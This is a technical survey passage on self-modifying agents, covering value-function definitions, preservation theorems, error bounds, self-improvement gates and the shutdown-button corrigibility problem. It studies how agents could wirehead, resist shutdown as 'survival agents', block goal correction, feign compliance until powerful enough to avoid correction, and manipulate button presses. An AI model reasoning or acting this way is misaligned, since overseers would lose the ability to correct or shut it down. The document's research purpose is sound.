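Omohundro's argument contains no equations. Hibbard proved a version of it for his self-modifying policy functions, $\pi(h)=(a,\pi')$. He defines their value by

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hae).$$

After every history, the policy function $\pi^*$ returns the pair $(a,\pi)$ with the highest value $v(\pi,ha)$. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that $\pi^*$ always chooses itself as its successor under three conditions: the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and $\pi^*$ switches to another policy function only if this is a strict improvement.

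The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history $h$, a pair $(a',\pi')$ is worth strictly more than every pair that keeps $\pi^*$, including $(a',\pi^*)$. These two pairs share an action, so each percept has the same probability under both, and $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$ after at least one percept $e$. The history $ha'e$ has the same utility in both cases, so $\pi'$ must choose a better pair after $ha'e$ than $\pi^*$ does. This is a contradiction, because $\pi^*$ chooses the best pair after every history.

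Hibbard had designed an agent that would not falsify its own observations, and he needed to know whether it might change its utility function to one that made falsifying them attractive. He concluded that it would change neither its utility function nor its discount factor.

Hibbard justifies the condition about strict improvement by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for no gain. He notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better, has the same rule. However, the rule can make an agent look safer than its reasoning is. An agent that fails to notice that self-modification has any effect will also see no strict improvement in it, and so will leave itself alone.

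### Whose utility function and whose policy?

The standard definition of value uses one utility function to score every step and one policy to choose every action. Once an action can change either of these, a definition has to specify which utility function scores the future and which policy will act in it. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions. Let $u$ be the agent's current utility function, and let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the utility function and policy that the action $a$ selects for the next step. Then

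$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha)&=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u'(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr],\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha)&=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr],\\
\text{realistic:}\quad Q^{\mathrm{re}}(ha)&=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{re},\pi'}(hae)\,\bigr],
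\end{aligned}$$

where in each case $V^\pi(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ takes after $h$.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, so $u'$ can change from step to step. Ignorant and realistic agents use today's function $u$ throughout, but they differ in the last term. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep acting whatever the action selects, while the realistic agent continues the calculation with $\pi'$. The realistic $Q$ has no policy in its superscript because the action determines the next policy.

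Expanded step by step, each definition becomes an expected sum of discounted utilities. The ignorant and hedonistic definitions use the ignorant measure for this expectation, and the realistic definition uses the realistic measure. The choice of measure does not affect the main result about hedonistic agents.

If an agent can change only its policy, $u'$ always equals $u$, and the hedonistic and ignorant definitions are the same. For the ignorant and realistic agents, a new utility function matters only through the new policy it brings.

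The chess agent shows how much the three definitions can differ. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the agent's normal play earns an average of 0.6 per step under its original utility function, the reward. Suppose also that it can submit the command that sets its utility to 1 in the same step as a good move. If it does, that step still earns 0.6, but from the second step on the agent plays arbitrary moves and earns 0.1 per step.

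| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present one | 6.0 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it will have then | 6.0 | 1.5 |

All three agents value keeping the utility function at $0.6/(1-0.9)=6.0$. The hedonistic agent scores every step after the command as 1, so it values changing the function at $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after the change, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent expects 0.6 on the first step and 0.1 on each later step, for a total of $0.6+0.9\cdot0.1/(1-0.9)=1.5$.

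An agent that submits the command will actually earn 1.5 by the original standard, whichever value function it used. The loss is $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4.5 here and positive for any $\gamma$ above 0. A realistic agent will therefore reject the command if it gives any weight to the next step.

### Hedonistic agents modify themselves

Theorem 14 in Everitt and colleagues' paper generalises the first row of the table. Let $u'$ be the utility function that is always 1, and let $\pi'$ be any policy that selects $u'$ at every step, whatever its world actions. Then $V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h)\le V^{\mathrm{he},\pi'}(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$.

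Under $\pi'$, the function that scores each step is $u'$, so each step contributes 1 and the total is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. No utility function gives more than 1 per step, so no policy can have a higher value.

The theorem shows that modifying is optimal, but not that it is the only optimal choice, since an agent already certain of earning 1 at every step gains nothing by it. In every other case, switching to the constant function is better than keeping the old one, and less extreme changes can be better too. In the chess example, a function that always returned 0.7 would be worth 7, compared with 6.0 for honest play.

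Everitt and colleagues point out that the same result holds for a hedonistic agent even if it correctly predicts which policy will act after the change. The agent would foresee that it is going to play terrible chess and still give that future a perfect score.

The agent's later behavior depends on details that Everitt and colleagues leave open. If being off would end its stream of utility, then staying on is worth up to 9 of its 10 points, and the agent has a strong reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or restoring its old function. They call the agent in this worst case a survival agent and compare it to a computer virus. If the new function also assigns a utility of 1 to the time after a shutdown, the agent has no reason to care whether it is on or off.

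They warn that designers can build hedonistic agents without meaning to. Reinforcement learning directs an agent to collect high utility at each time step, and if that utility comes from whatever function is installed at the time, the agent has an incentive to install one that is easy to maximize. A related weakness can exist even when the utility function never changes. Omohundro describes a chess robot that tries to maximize the number in its win register, and can do this by adding to the number without playing. His remedy is a utility function that refers to what should happen in the world.

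### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Omohundro takes it as obvious that a rational agent judges the future by its present goal. Some philosophers disagree. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the failure would come only after it had given up the goal.

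The online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* contains a good counterexample. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper, it isn't irrational for her to leave the button alone, since on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she wants the wall to be blue, knows she must keep the goal for that to happen, and decides not to keep it.

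Another participant suspects that the paper's argument amounts to Theorem 14. Southan rejects this because the paper claims only that self-modification would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will modify themselves. In his view, an agent can evaluate the future by its present goal and still regard failures as irrelevant once it has given the goal up.

This last idea is hard to turn into a value function. Suppose the chess agent leaves out every step after it has dropped its goal. Modifying then has a value of 0.6 and keeping the goal has a value of 6.0, so the agent keeps it. But if we subtract 1, the maximum utility, from the utility of every step, the values become −0.4 and −4.0, and the agent drops the goal. The same subtraction never changes the preferences of an ordinary agent of this kind. The proposal would need a further rule for comparing futures in which the agent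 has the goal for different lengths of time.

Southan and his coauthors can still be right that nothing in the concept of rationality forces an agent to use its present utility function, and Everitt and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They conclude that goal preservation works only if the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function, and they recommend building agents that way. Southan grants in the discussion that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it. Gallow reaches a result of this weaker kind in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to show that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are picked at random.

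### Ignorant agents are indifferent

Theorem 15 concerns agents that judge the future by their present utility function but overlook that another policy may choose their future actions. Take two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ that are identical except that, after one history $h$, they select different successors but the same world action. Assume the belief, the utility function and all available policies are modification-independent. Then $V^{\mathrm{ig},\tilde\pi}(h)=V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h)$.

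The equality holds because both policies take the same world action at $h$, so every percept has the same probability and the resulting histories have the same utility. The ignorant calculation then takes all further actions from $\pi$ in one case and $\tilde\pi$ in the other, and these two policies agree after $h$. The histories contain different policy names, but a modification-independent policy does not react to them, so every later term is also equal. Without the restriction to modification-independent policies, $\pi$ could act badly whenever a certain name appears in its history, and the equality could fail.

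An ignorant agent is thus indifferent to changing itself, and it may select a disastrous successor just because of how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe its main risk as accidental self-damage. They also observe that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents, since an agent that changes only for a strict improvement will keep its policy when it values both options at 6.0. This tie-breaking rule protects an agent that has misunderstood its situation.

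That protection disappears when the harmful action also brings a small benefit. In the formal model, the agent can always take the beneficial world action without the harmful modification, but in reality the two may be inseparable. Suppose the chess agent can reach a slightly better position with a command that also corrupts its program. The first step earns 0.65 and each later step earns 0.1. An ignorant agent values this at 6.05 and accepts it for the extra 0.05, while a realistic agent values it at 1.55 and refuses.

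Agents with a dualistic picture of themselves are typically ignorant in this sense. But an agent could know that it is modifiable and still use the ignorant value function because its designers chose that function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes algorithms for both options, called TI-ignoring and TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency). Both score the future with the current reward function.

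The TI-ignoring algorithm calculates the total reward the agent would expect from following each policy to the end, then takes the first action of the best policy. The TI-considering algorithm also has to predict how the reward function will change. It works backwards from the last time step, because the best action now depends on how later versions of the agent, with their own reward functions, would respond. The TI-ignoring algorithm is simpler, and it has the further advantage that the agent has no reason to resist correction, because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function.

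### An optimal policy and its name

Everitt and colleagues must first show that optimal realistic agents exist, because an agent choosing among infinitely many policy names may have no best action. For example, an agent that names a positive whole number $n$ and receives utility $1-1/n$ can always do better by naming a larger number.

Their proof removes the names and then puts one back.

1. An initial policy $\pi$ determines which policy acts at the second step, which in turn determines the one after that, and so on. All the policies are deterministic, so $\pi$ fixes a single world action for each sequence of world actions and percepts that can occur. Call this rule $\check\pi$, the world policy associated with $\pi$.
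2. Names affect neither the percepts nor the utilities. The realistic value of $\pi$ is therefore equal to the ordinary value of $\check\pi$ in the model without self-modification.
3. In that ordinary model the set of actions is finite, and an optimal world policy $\check\pi^*$ exists.
4. Create a new name $p^*$ and let it stand for the policy that always takes the world action of $\check\pi^*$ and then selects $p^*$ again:
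$$\pi^*(h)=(\check\pi^*(\check h),\,p^*),\qquad \iota(p^*)=\pi^*.$$

The world policy associated with $\pi^*$ is $\check\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ has the highest possible value. It is also non-modifying and ignores any names in its history. The new name enlarges the set of actions but does not make a better policy possible, because every policy in the enlarged model has the same value as some world policy, and the new name adds no world policies.

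The third step uses a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. Its proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit. There are only finitely many ways to choose the first action, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree on it. Among these, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on. The choices they agree on form a single policy. For every $n$, this policy matches policies in the sequence with values arbitrarily close to the upper limit for the first $n$ steps. Discounting makes everything after those steps worth at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, so the single policy's value equals the upper limit. With infinitely many names, the argument would fail at the first action, because every policy in the sequence could select a different successor.

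If the agent changes its utility function instead of its policy, the utility function serves as the name of a policy, and the only question is whether an optimal policy exists.

### Realistic agents make only harmless changes

We now have one optimal policy that never modifies itself. This is roughly as strong as Hibbard's conclusion, though Hibbard assumes that an optimal policy exists. It leaves open whether other optimal policies might do something terrible. Theorem 16 rules this out. Let the belief $\rho$ and the initial utility function $u_1$ be modification-independent, and let the initial policy $\pi_1$ be optimal for the realistic value function. For every time $t$, and every history $h$ that the agent reaches by following its successive policies,

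$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

where the subscript on $Q$ means that $u_1$ scores the future. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good by its original standard as the one its original policy would have taken.

The proof is by induction over time. At the first step the acting policy is $\pi_1$, which is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that $\pi_t$ acts optimally after $h$, takes the world action $\check a$ and selects $\pi_{t+1}$.

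1. Suppose, for contradiction, that $\pi_{t+1}$ would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept $e'$.
2. Compare what $\pi_t$ did with taking the same world action $\check a$ and selecting $\pi_1$. The probabilities of the percepts and the utility of this step are the same in both cases.
3. After every percept, $\pi_{t+1}$ is worth at most as much as $\pi_1$, and after $e'$ it is worth strictly less.
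4. The agent gives $e'$ a positive probability, so selecting $\pi_{t+1}$ has a strictly lower value than selecting $\pi_1$. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi_t$ acts optimally. Hence $\pi_{t+1}$ must also act optimally, whichever percept arrives.

The comparison must also allow for $\pi_1$ using the names in its history to act differently depending on which successor the agent selected. This cannot change the value of $\pi_1$. The optimal policy from the existence proof ignores names, so its value does not depend on them, and $\pi_1$ has the same value because it is also optimal.

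For instance, a realistic learner in the earlier two-step example will not select the policy that always takes $b$, because it would lose 0.09 by doing so.

Hibbard's proposition shows that one non-modifying policy is optimal, and his agent keeps its policy function because it has a rule against pointless changes. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties between equally good options in any way it likes, and show that every optimal policy is still essentially non-modifying. The agent may rewrite its code at every step, as long as each new version makes equally good choices. This result is more useful for safety because it rules out harmful self-modification under every optimal policy, not just one.

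A participant in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives an example of a harmless goal change. An agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it plans to collect materials first and make the paperclips afterwards. If killing could never help it make more paperclips, it can drop the restriction on killing while it collects the materials and still do exactly the same thing. But if the agent assigns any probability to a percept after which killing would become useful to its successor, dropping the restriction lowers expected utility under the original utility function, and a realistic agent will keep the restriction.

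None of this requires the agent to be averse to self-modification. Omohundro doubts that such an aversion would work, because an agent averse to editing its own source code could still build a second agent to run the improved code, or add an interpreted layer on top of itself and make its changes there.

### What the guarantee depends on

Theorem 16 covers only the histories the agent reaches through its own choices. Suppose the chess agent opens its first game by advancing the king's pawn, and at the same time selects a policy that plays well in general but resigns every game if its history begins with the queen's pawn. This does the agent no harm, because its history will never begin that way. Everitt and colleagues say that such defects should never affect what the agent does, which is true within their model because the agent always carries out the actions it chooses. The robot with the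 magnet on its casing is a counterexample from outside the model. Its history contains actions it did not choose, and the theorem does not rule out that an earlier modification left it with a bad policy for those histories.

The proof also requires the agent to give every percept a positive probability, which Everitt and colleagues build into their definition of a belief. If the chess agent were certain that no opponent would ever play a particular opening, it could select a policy that loses every game after seeing that opening. Hutter's universal mixture gives every percept a positive probability, but that probability may be very small. If the agent thinks the opening has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at the next step, losing every game after it lowers the policy's value by at most $0.9\cdot10\cdot10^{-6}$, or 0.000009. An agent avoids a loss that small only if it compares values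 exactly, so the theorem gives little assurance about agents whose choices are only close to optimal.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected $u_1$-utility under the realistic measure, which is the same quantity as the realistic value function. They admit that it is therefore "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. The theorem's proof also had to show that every later policy acts well, however the agent breaks ties. Because the expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs, a bad prior may keep a realistic agent from ever trying the best action. In that case, the theorem ensures only that the agent's successors are no worse when judged by the same prior. The theorem also does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report false wins.

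The theorem's assumptions exclude Omohundro's three exceptions, so the exceptions do not contradict it. A utility function that refers to its own stored copy is not modification-independent. The model has no storage costs, so the agent gains nothing by deleting part of its utility function to save space. If an opponent is deterred by what he sees in the agent's code, the agent's percepts depend on its modifications, which the assumption about beliefs rules out.

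The last of these could matter a great deal in the real world. Suppose an operator will switch the chess agent off after the current step unless its utility function gives checkers the same weight as chess. With the new function, the agent would spend half its time on checkers and earn only 0.3 per step at chess. Under its current utility function $u_1$, refusing is worth 0.6, since it earns nothing once it is off, and accepting is worth $0.6+0.9\cdot0.3/(1-0.9)=3.3$. An agent that used the realistic value function and understood the situation would therefore change its goal. Such an agent maximizes expected $u_1$-utility, which normally, but not always, means keeping $u_1$.

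The most demanding assumption is still that the agent knows exactly what each modification does. Suppose a patch would raise the chess agent's later earnings from 0.6 to 0.7 per step if it works, but has probability $q$ of ruining its play and reducing them to 0.1. Installing the patch is worth $0.6+9\,[\,0.7(1-q)+0.1q\,]=6.9-5.4q$, so a realistic agent installs it if it believes that $q$ is below one in six. If the true risk is one in two, the patch is worth only 4.2, and the agent makes a harmful change even though its value function is the right one.

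A careful agent would test the patch first, but no test can be fully reliable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a related limit on the relation between an agent and its proposed modification. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which makes it possible to write programs whose behaviour depends on their own source code. For example, a patch could run the agent's test on itself and play badly if it passes. According to the paper, better proxies for improvement cannot remove this limit by themselves, and the agent has to consider only a finite set of proposals and bound its evaluation of each.

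A patch that does well on sample games may do badly on new ones. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that decision-theoretic accounts of self-modification leave open whether the modified agent will still do well on cases it has not seen. An agent that keeps enlarging the set of programs it could become will eventually find one that does well on the sample games by luck. A better score is therefore good evidence of improvement only if that set stays limited relative to the amount of data the agent has.

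## Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee covers realistic agents that always choose an action with exactly the highest value, which no real program can do in a complex environment. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when the agent is only nearly rational. If the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, belief or discount factor, self-modification does no additional harm. But if it chooses slightly imperfectly, its successors can become exponentially worse until they achieve nothing.

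### Four imperfections and their bounds

Tětek and colleagues keep the model in which each action names the next policy, and they keep the assumption of modification-independence. They then weaken the realistic agent in four ways:

- An $\varepsilon$-optimizer may take an action whose value is up to $\varepsilon$ below the best, so that $Q(h\,\pi(h))\ge\sup_a Q(ha)-\varepsilon$.
- An $\varepsilon$-misaligned agent has a utility function $u$ that differs from the intended function $u^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ after any history.
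- An $\varepsilon$-ignorant agent has a belief that is slightly wrong. After any history and action, the probability it gives to any set of next percepts is off by at most $\varepsilon$.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor $\gamma$ that is smaller than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

The last three agents choose perfectly by their own standards. The letter $\varepsilon$ measures total future value for the first agent, utility per step for the second, and probability for the third.

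The loss at step $t$ is the highest expected value any policy could achieve from then on, given the same history, minus the agent's own expected value. The table gives the largest possible loss for each imperfection.

| Imperfection | Without self-modification | With self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | $\varepsilon$ | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ on average |
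| Utility function | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | the same |
| Belief | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}-\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | the same |
| Discount factor | about $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^{k}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, with $k=-1/\log_2\gamma$ | the same |

Only one entry depends on $t$. Because the comparison starts from the agent's present situation, it leaves out any opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

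### How a small error grows

Take $\gamma=0.9$, so that the most an agent can earn is 10, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$, or one per cent of that. The agent can use up its permitted error by taking a slightly worse world action now. It can also take the best world action and select a slightly worse successor, in which case the error grows as follows:

1. The first policy acts perfectly and puts its whole allowance of 0.1 into the choice of successor. The successor starts one step later, when losses count only 0.9 times as much. It can therefore fall short by $0.1/0.9=0.111$, measured from its own first step.
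2. The second policy also acts perfectly and passes everything on. The third policy can fall short by $0.111/0.9=0.123$.
3. The allowance keeps growing by 11 per cent per step and doubles about every 6.6 steps, until it reaches 10 and there is nothing left to lose.

In symbols, let $L_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and $c_t$ the part of it that comes from the current world action. Then

$$L_t=c_t+\gamma\,\mathbb E[L_{t+1}],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[L_{t+1}]=\frac{L_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

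Since $c_t$ is never negative, the first policy's total loss is at least the average of $\gamma^{t-1}L_t$. This total is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives the bound in the table.

The equation also shows that an error need not grow. If an agent loses 0.01 on its world action at every step, it leaves an allowance of $(0.1-0.01)/0.9=0.1$ for the next step, the same as it started with, and the allowance grows only if the agent postpones its losses.

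Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that acts well at first and badly ever after. Its environment has a single percept and two world actions, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0. Each policy $\pi_i$ selects $\pi_{i+1}$ as its successor. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the first step, the loss is $10\cdot0.9^{44}=0.097$, just under the permitted 0.1.

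| Step | Bound without self-modification | Bound with self-modification | Loss of the constructed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 6.09 | 5.90 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |

Greater accuracy delays failure by surprisingly few steps. If $\varepsilon$ is a thousand times smaller, the worst-case agent fails completely at step 111 instead of step 45.

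A fixed policy could also take the good action 44 times and the bad one ever after, and it too would be an $\varepsilon$-optimizer at the first step. One could therefore object that self-modification has nothing to do with this. The objection is fair to the final theorem as Tětek and colleagues state it, because the theorem requires the fixed agent to be an $\varepsilon$-optimizer only at the start. The bound of 0.1 holds for a fixed agent only if it is an $\varepsilon$-optimizer after every history.

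The contrast still holds under that stricter requirement, however. The first policy in the construction meets the requirement, because whenever $\pi_1$ is in control it takes the good action and starts a new run of 44 good steps. If it could not hand over control, it would take the good action forever. Self-modification is harmful here because a policy that is good after every history can select successors that are not. Because the first policy is good after every history, restoring it later never lowers the agent's expected value by more than $\varepsilon$. Restoring it at step 45 would raise that value from 0 to 9.9.

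The bound applies only to the average over percepts, and an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. If a successor fails only after a rare percept, like the chess agent's unlikely opening, the expected loss beforehand is small. If that percept has probability 0.01, the expected loss is $0.01\cdot0.9\cdot10=0.09$, which is permissible, but one time in a hundred the agent has lost the full 10 by step 2.

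Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives a short proof of Everitt and colleagues' theorem. The average loss is then zero, and since no loss can be negative, the loss is zero after every history with positive probability. Everitt and colleagues define a belief as giving every percept a positive probability, as do Tětek and colleagues, so every history the agent can reach has positive probability. Tětek and colleagues' objection that the original theorem wrongly includes reachable histories with probability zero therefore doesn't apply to the model in either paper.

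### Why errors in knowledge do not grow

A misaligned agent chooses perfectly by its own utility function $u$, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Its successors also act optimally for $u$, and the gap between $u$ and the intended function does not grow over time.

The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. Suppose two actions have intended utilities of 1 and 0.8, but the agent's utility function gives both 0.9. The agent may take the worse action every time, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it loses $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$. This loss exceeds the bound for the imperfect chooser until step 30.

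Errors in the belief accumulate over the steps of a prediction. If each step's prediction can be off by 0.01, a prediction about the next 44 steps can be off by as much as $1-0.99^{44}=0.36$. But the agent faces the same problem from every starting point, so the bound on its loss stays the same. For $\gamma=0.9$, the formula in the table gives a bound of 1.65. This formula counts the utility of the present history, which the agent already knows, as the first term of the value. If the first term is instead the utility after the next percept, as in the value functions defined earlier, the bound must be multiplied by $1/\gamma$, which gives 1.83.

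This result assumes that the agent's belief is very accurate, because the error must be small after every history, including those that follow actions the agent has never tried. The convergence theorem for AIXI guarantees accurate predictions only for the policy the agent follows.

For the impatient agent, $k$ is the number of steps it takes for its discount weight to halve, about 6.6 when $\gamma=0.9$. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign in the exponent.) Suppose this agent must choose between utility 1 for seven steps followed by 0 forever, and utility 0 for seven steps followed by 1 forever. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The agent loses 86.4, close to the bound of 87.2, so the loss can be very large even though it doesn't grow.

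Tětek and colleagues add the four bounds for an agent with all four imperfections, and note that adjusting the discount factor $\gamma$ can sometimes improve the total. A higher $\gamma$ makes the agent less impatient and slows the growth of its choice errors, but it increases the loss from a wrong utility function.

### What a worst case can show

The theorem shows that designers who know only that an agent starts out as an $\varepsilon$-optimizer cannot guarantee that it will still work later, however small $\varepsilon$ is. It does not establish how likely the decline is. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly, and the agent they construct is certainly contrived, since it makes no mistakes for 44 steps while leaving its later selves an ever larger shortfall in reward.

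The paper also covers random errors for two of the other imperfections. When errors in the utility function are random rather than chosen to do the most damage, the agent's expected loss in a simple example is still a quarter of the worst case. Random errors in the belief also cause a loss that is a fixed fraction of the worst case. The paper gives no such result for imperfect choice, the only imperfection whose effects can grow.

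A simple model suggests that random errors of this kind would be much less damaging. Suppose the agent always takes the best world action, but at each step has a small, constant chance of selecting a successor that never earns anything. With $\gamma=0.9$, a chance of about 1 in 900 uses up the whole allowance of 0.1. The average loss is then about 0.6 at step 45, compared with 10 for the constructed agent. It still reaches 6.8 by step 1,000, because the damage is permanent.

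The assumption that the agent can make any modification is harder to defend here than in Everitt and colleagues' work. The upper bound also applies to agents with fewer options, but the construction that reaches it requires a long series of suitable successors, which a real agent may not be able to create. Tětek and colleagues suspect that an agent embedded in a complex environment could make almost any change given enough time, though they say this needs checking.

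Tětek and colleagues have more serious doubts about discounting. If $\gamma$ describes what the designers really want, the decline hardly matters, because it comes at a time they care little about. The total loss is also never more than $\varepsilon$. The decline becomes a problem if the designers care about the distant future and chose a low $\gamma$ only to make planning easier. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. One candidate is a finite lifetime without discounting. With $\gamma=1$, passing a loss on to a successor does not make it larger, so the average loss could never exceed the original $\varepsilon$. But coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best total over a long lifetime is a much stricter requirement.

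They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent can make the same errors when reasoning about its imperfection. The model also has no operators who could notice the decline and restore an earlier version.

### Later work

The bound cannot be tightened much within this model, because the constructed agent's loss is always at least $\gamma$ times the bound. The remaining gap is the analysis of typical agents, which later work does not seem to have filled. The survey *Rationality in current era* (2022) restates the result without extending it.

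More recent papers study a related problem in a different setting, where a separate gate tests each proposed change to a program before accepting it. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the probability that the gate ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. They allow the $k$-th test an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, so the total is at most $\delta$ however many tests there are. With $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.025 for the first test and about 0.0005 for the tenth. By contrast, the allowance of a self-modifying $\varepsilon$-optimizer can grow with every step.

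Wu and colleagues tried several acceptance rules on a numerical integration task, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Under one rule, the program adopted every change that did better on eight sampled problems. At one of the two accuracy levels they tested, 76.5 per cent of the runs under this rule included at least one useless or harmful change.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a more lenient gate that tolerates small losses and limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose more than that. They tested it on language-model agents that edit their own prompts and tools. When a gate accepted any change with a higher validation score, 45.59 per cent of the accepted changes made the agent worse, compared with 2.78 per cent under their method. Tolerated losses can still add up, and Wu and colleagues point to earlier research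 on medical prediction models, where this gradual decline is known as bio-creep.

Either gate would probably stop the constructed agent. Wu and colleagues' gate would reject the second policy, which is no better than the first, and Gao and colleagues' gate would reject the 45th, whose score drops from 1 to 0. But both gates would miss a program that works well now and is due to fail later, because they compare present scores. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate, and Wu and colleagues place theirs outside the part of the system that can change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that if the process that selects successors can change, any guarantee for the old process must be checked again. It lists as an open question how well such requirements hold over long sequences of updates.

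## Correction, value learning and exploration

A realistic agent, which foresees the effects of self-modification and scores the future by its present utility function, protects that function even if it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent can frustrate its designers by resisting correction of its goal, stopping itself from learning what its goal should be, or switching off its own exploration. In each case, the agent judges whether a change is worthwhile by using a part of itself that its designers distrust.

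### Resisting correction

Suppose the designers of the chess agent realise that they wanted it to teach chess, and $u_1$ rewards only winning. They plan to install the right function, $u^*$, after the current step. Write $\pi_u$ for a policy that is optimal for $u$. By the agent's present standard, the correction costs

$$\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V_{u_1}^{\pi_{u_1}}-V_{u_1}^{\pi_{u^*}}\bigr].$$

This loss cannot be negative, because no policy does better under $u_1$ than $\pi_{u_1}$. If the corrected agent would do as badly under $u_1$ as the one that set its utility to 1, the loss is again 4.5, and a realistic agent would give up its entire 0.6 for the current step to block the correction. An ignorant agent expects to go on acting as it does now, so it would give up nothing.

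Telling the agent about the mistake does not help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent can know its programmers intended $u^*$ and still rate a change to $u^*$ poorly, because it rates the change by $u_1$. It may even have reason to behave as $u^*$ requires until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent must also not deceive its programmers, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must keep any successor it creates open to correction.

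One possible remedy is to penalise deception in the utility function. Soares and colleagues reject this because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Even if it finds none, its programmers have built an agent that searches for ways to harm them.

"Corrigibility" studies the problem in a simple model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and takes a second action. It maximises $U_N$, the utility function for normal operation, if they don't press it, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down, if they do.

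Suppose normal operation is worth 6 and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5. By sacrificing 0.2 of the value of normal operation, the agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. What it does depends on how much utility $U_S$ gives for shutting down:

| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
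| 1 | 3.50 | 5.32 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.82 | 5.98 |
| 9 | 7.50 | 6.12 | 8.68 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down and continuing to run are about equally good. If shutting down is worth too much, the agent may misbehave on purpose to make the programmers press the button. A balance set in advance also won't last. An agent that wins a lottery, for example, has more to lose from shutting down.

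### Indifference to the button

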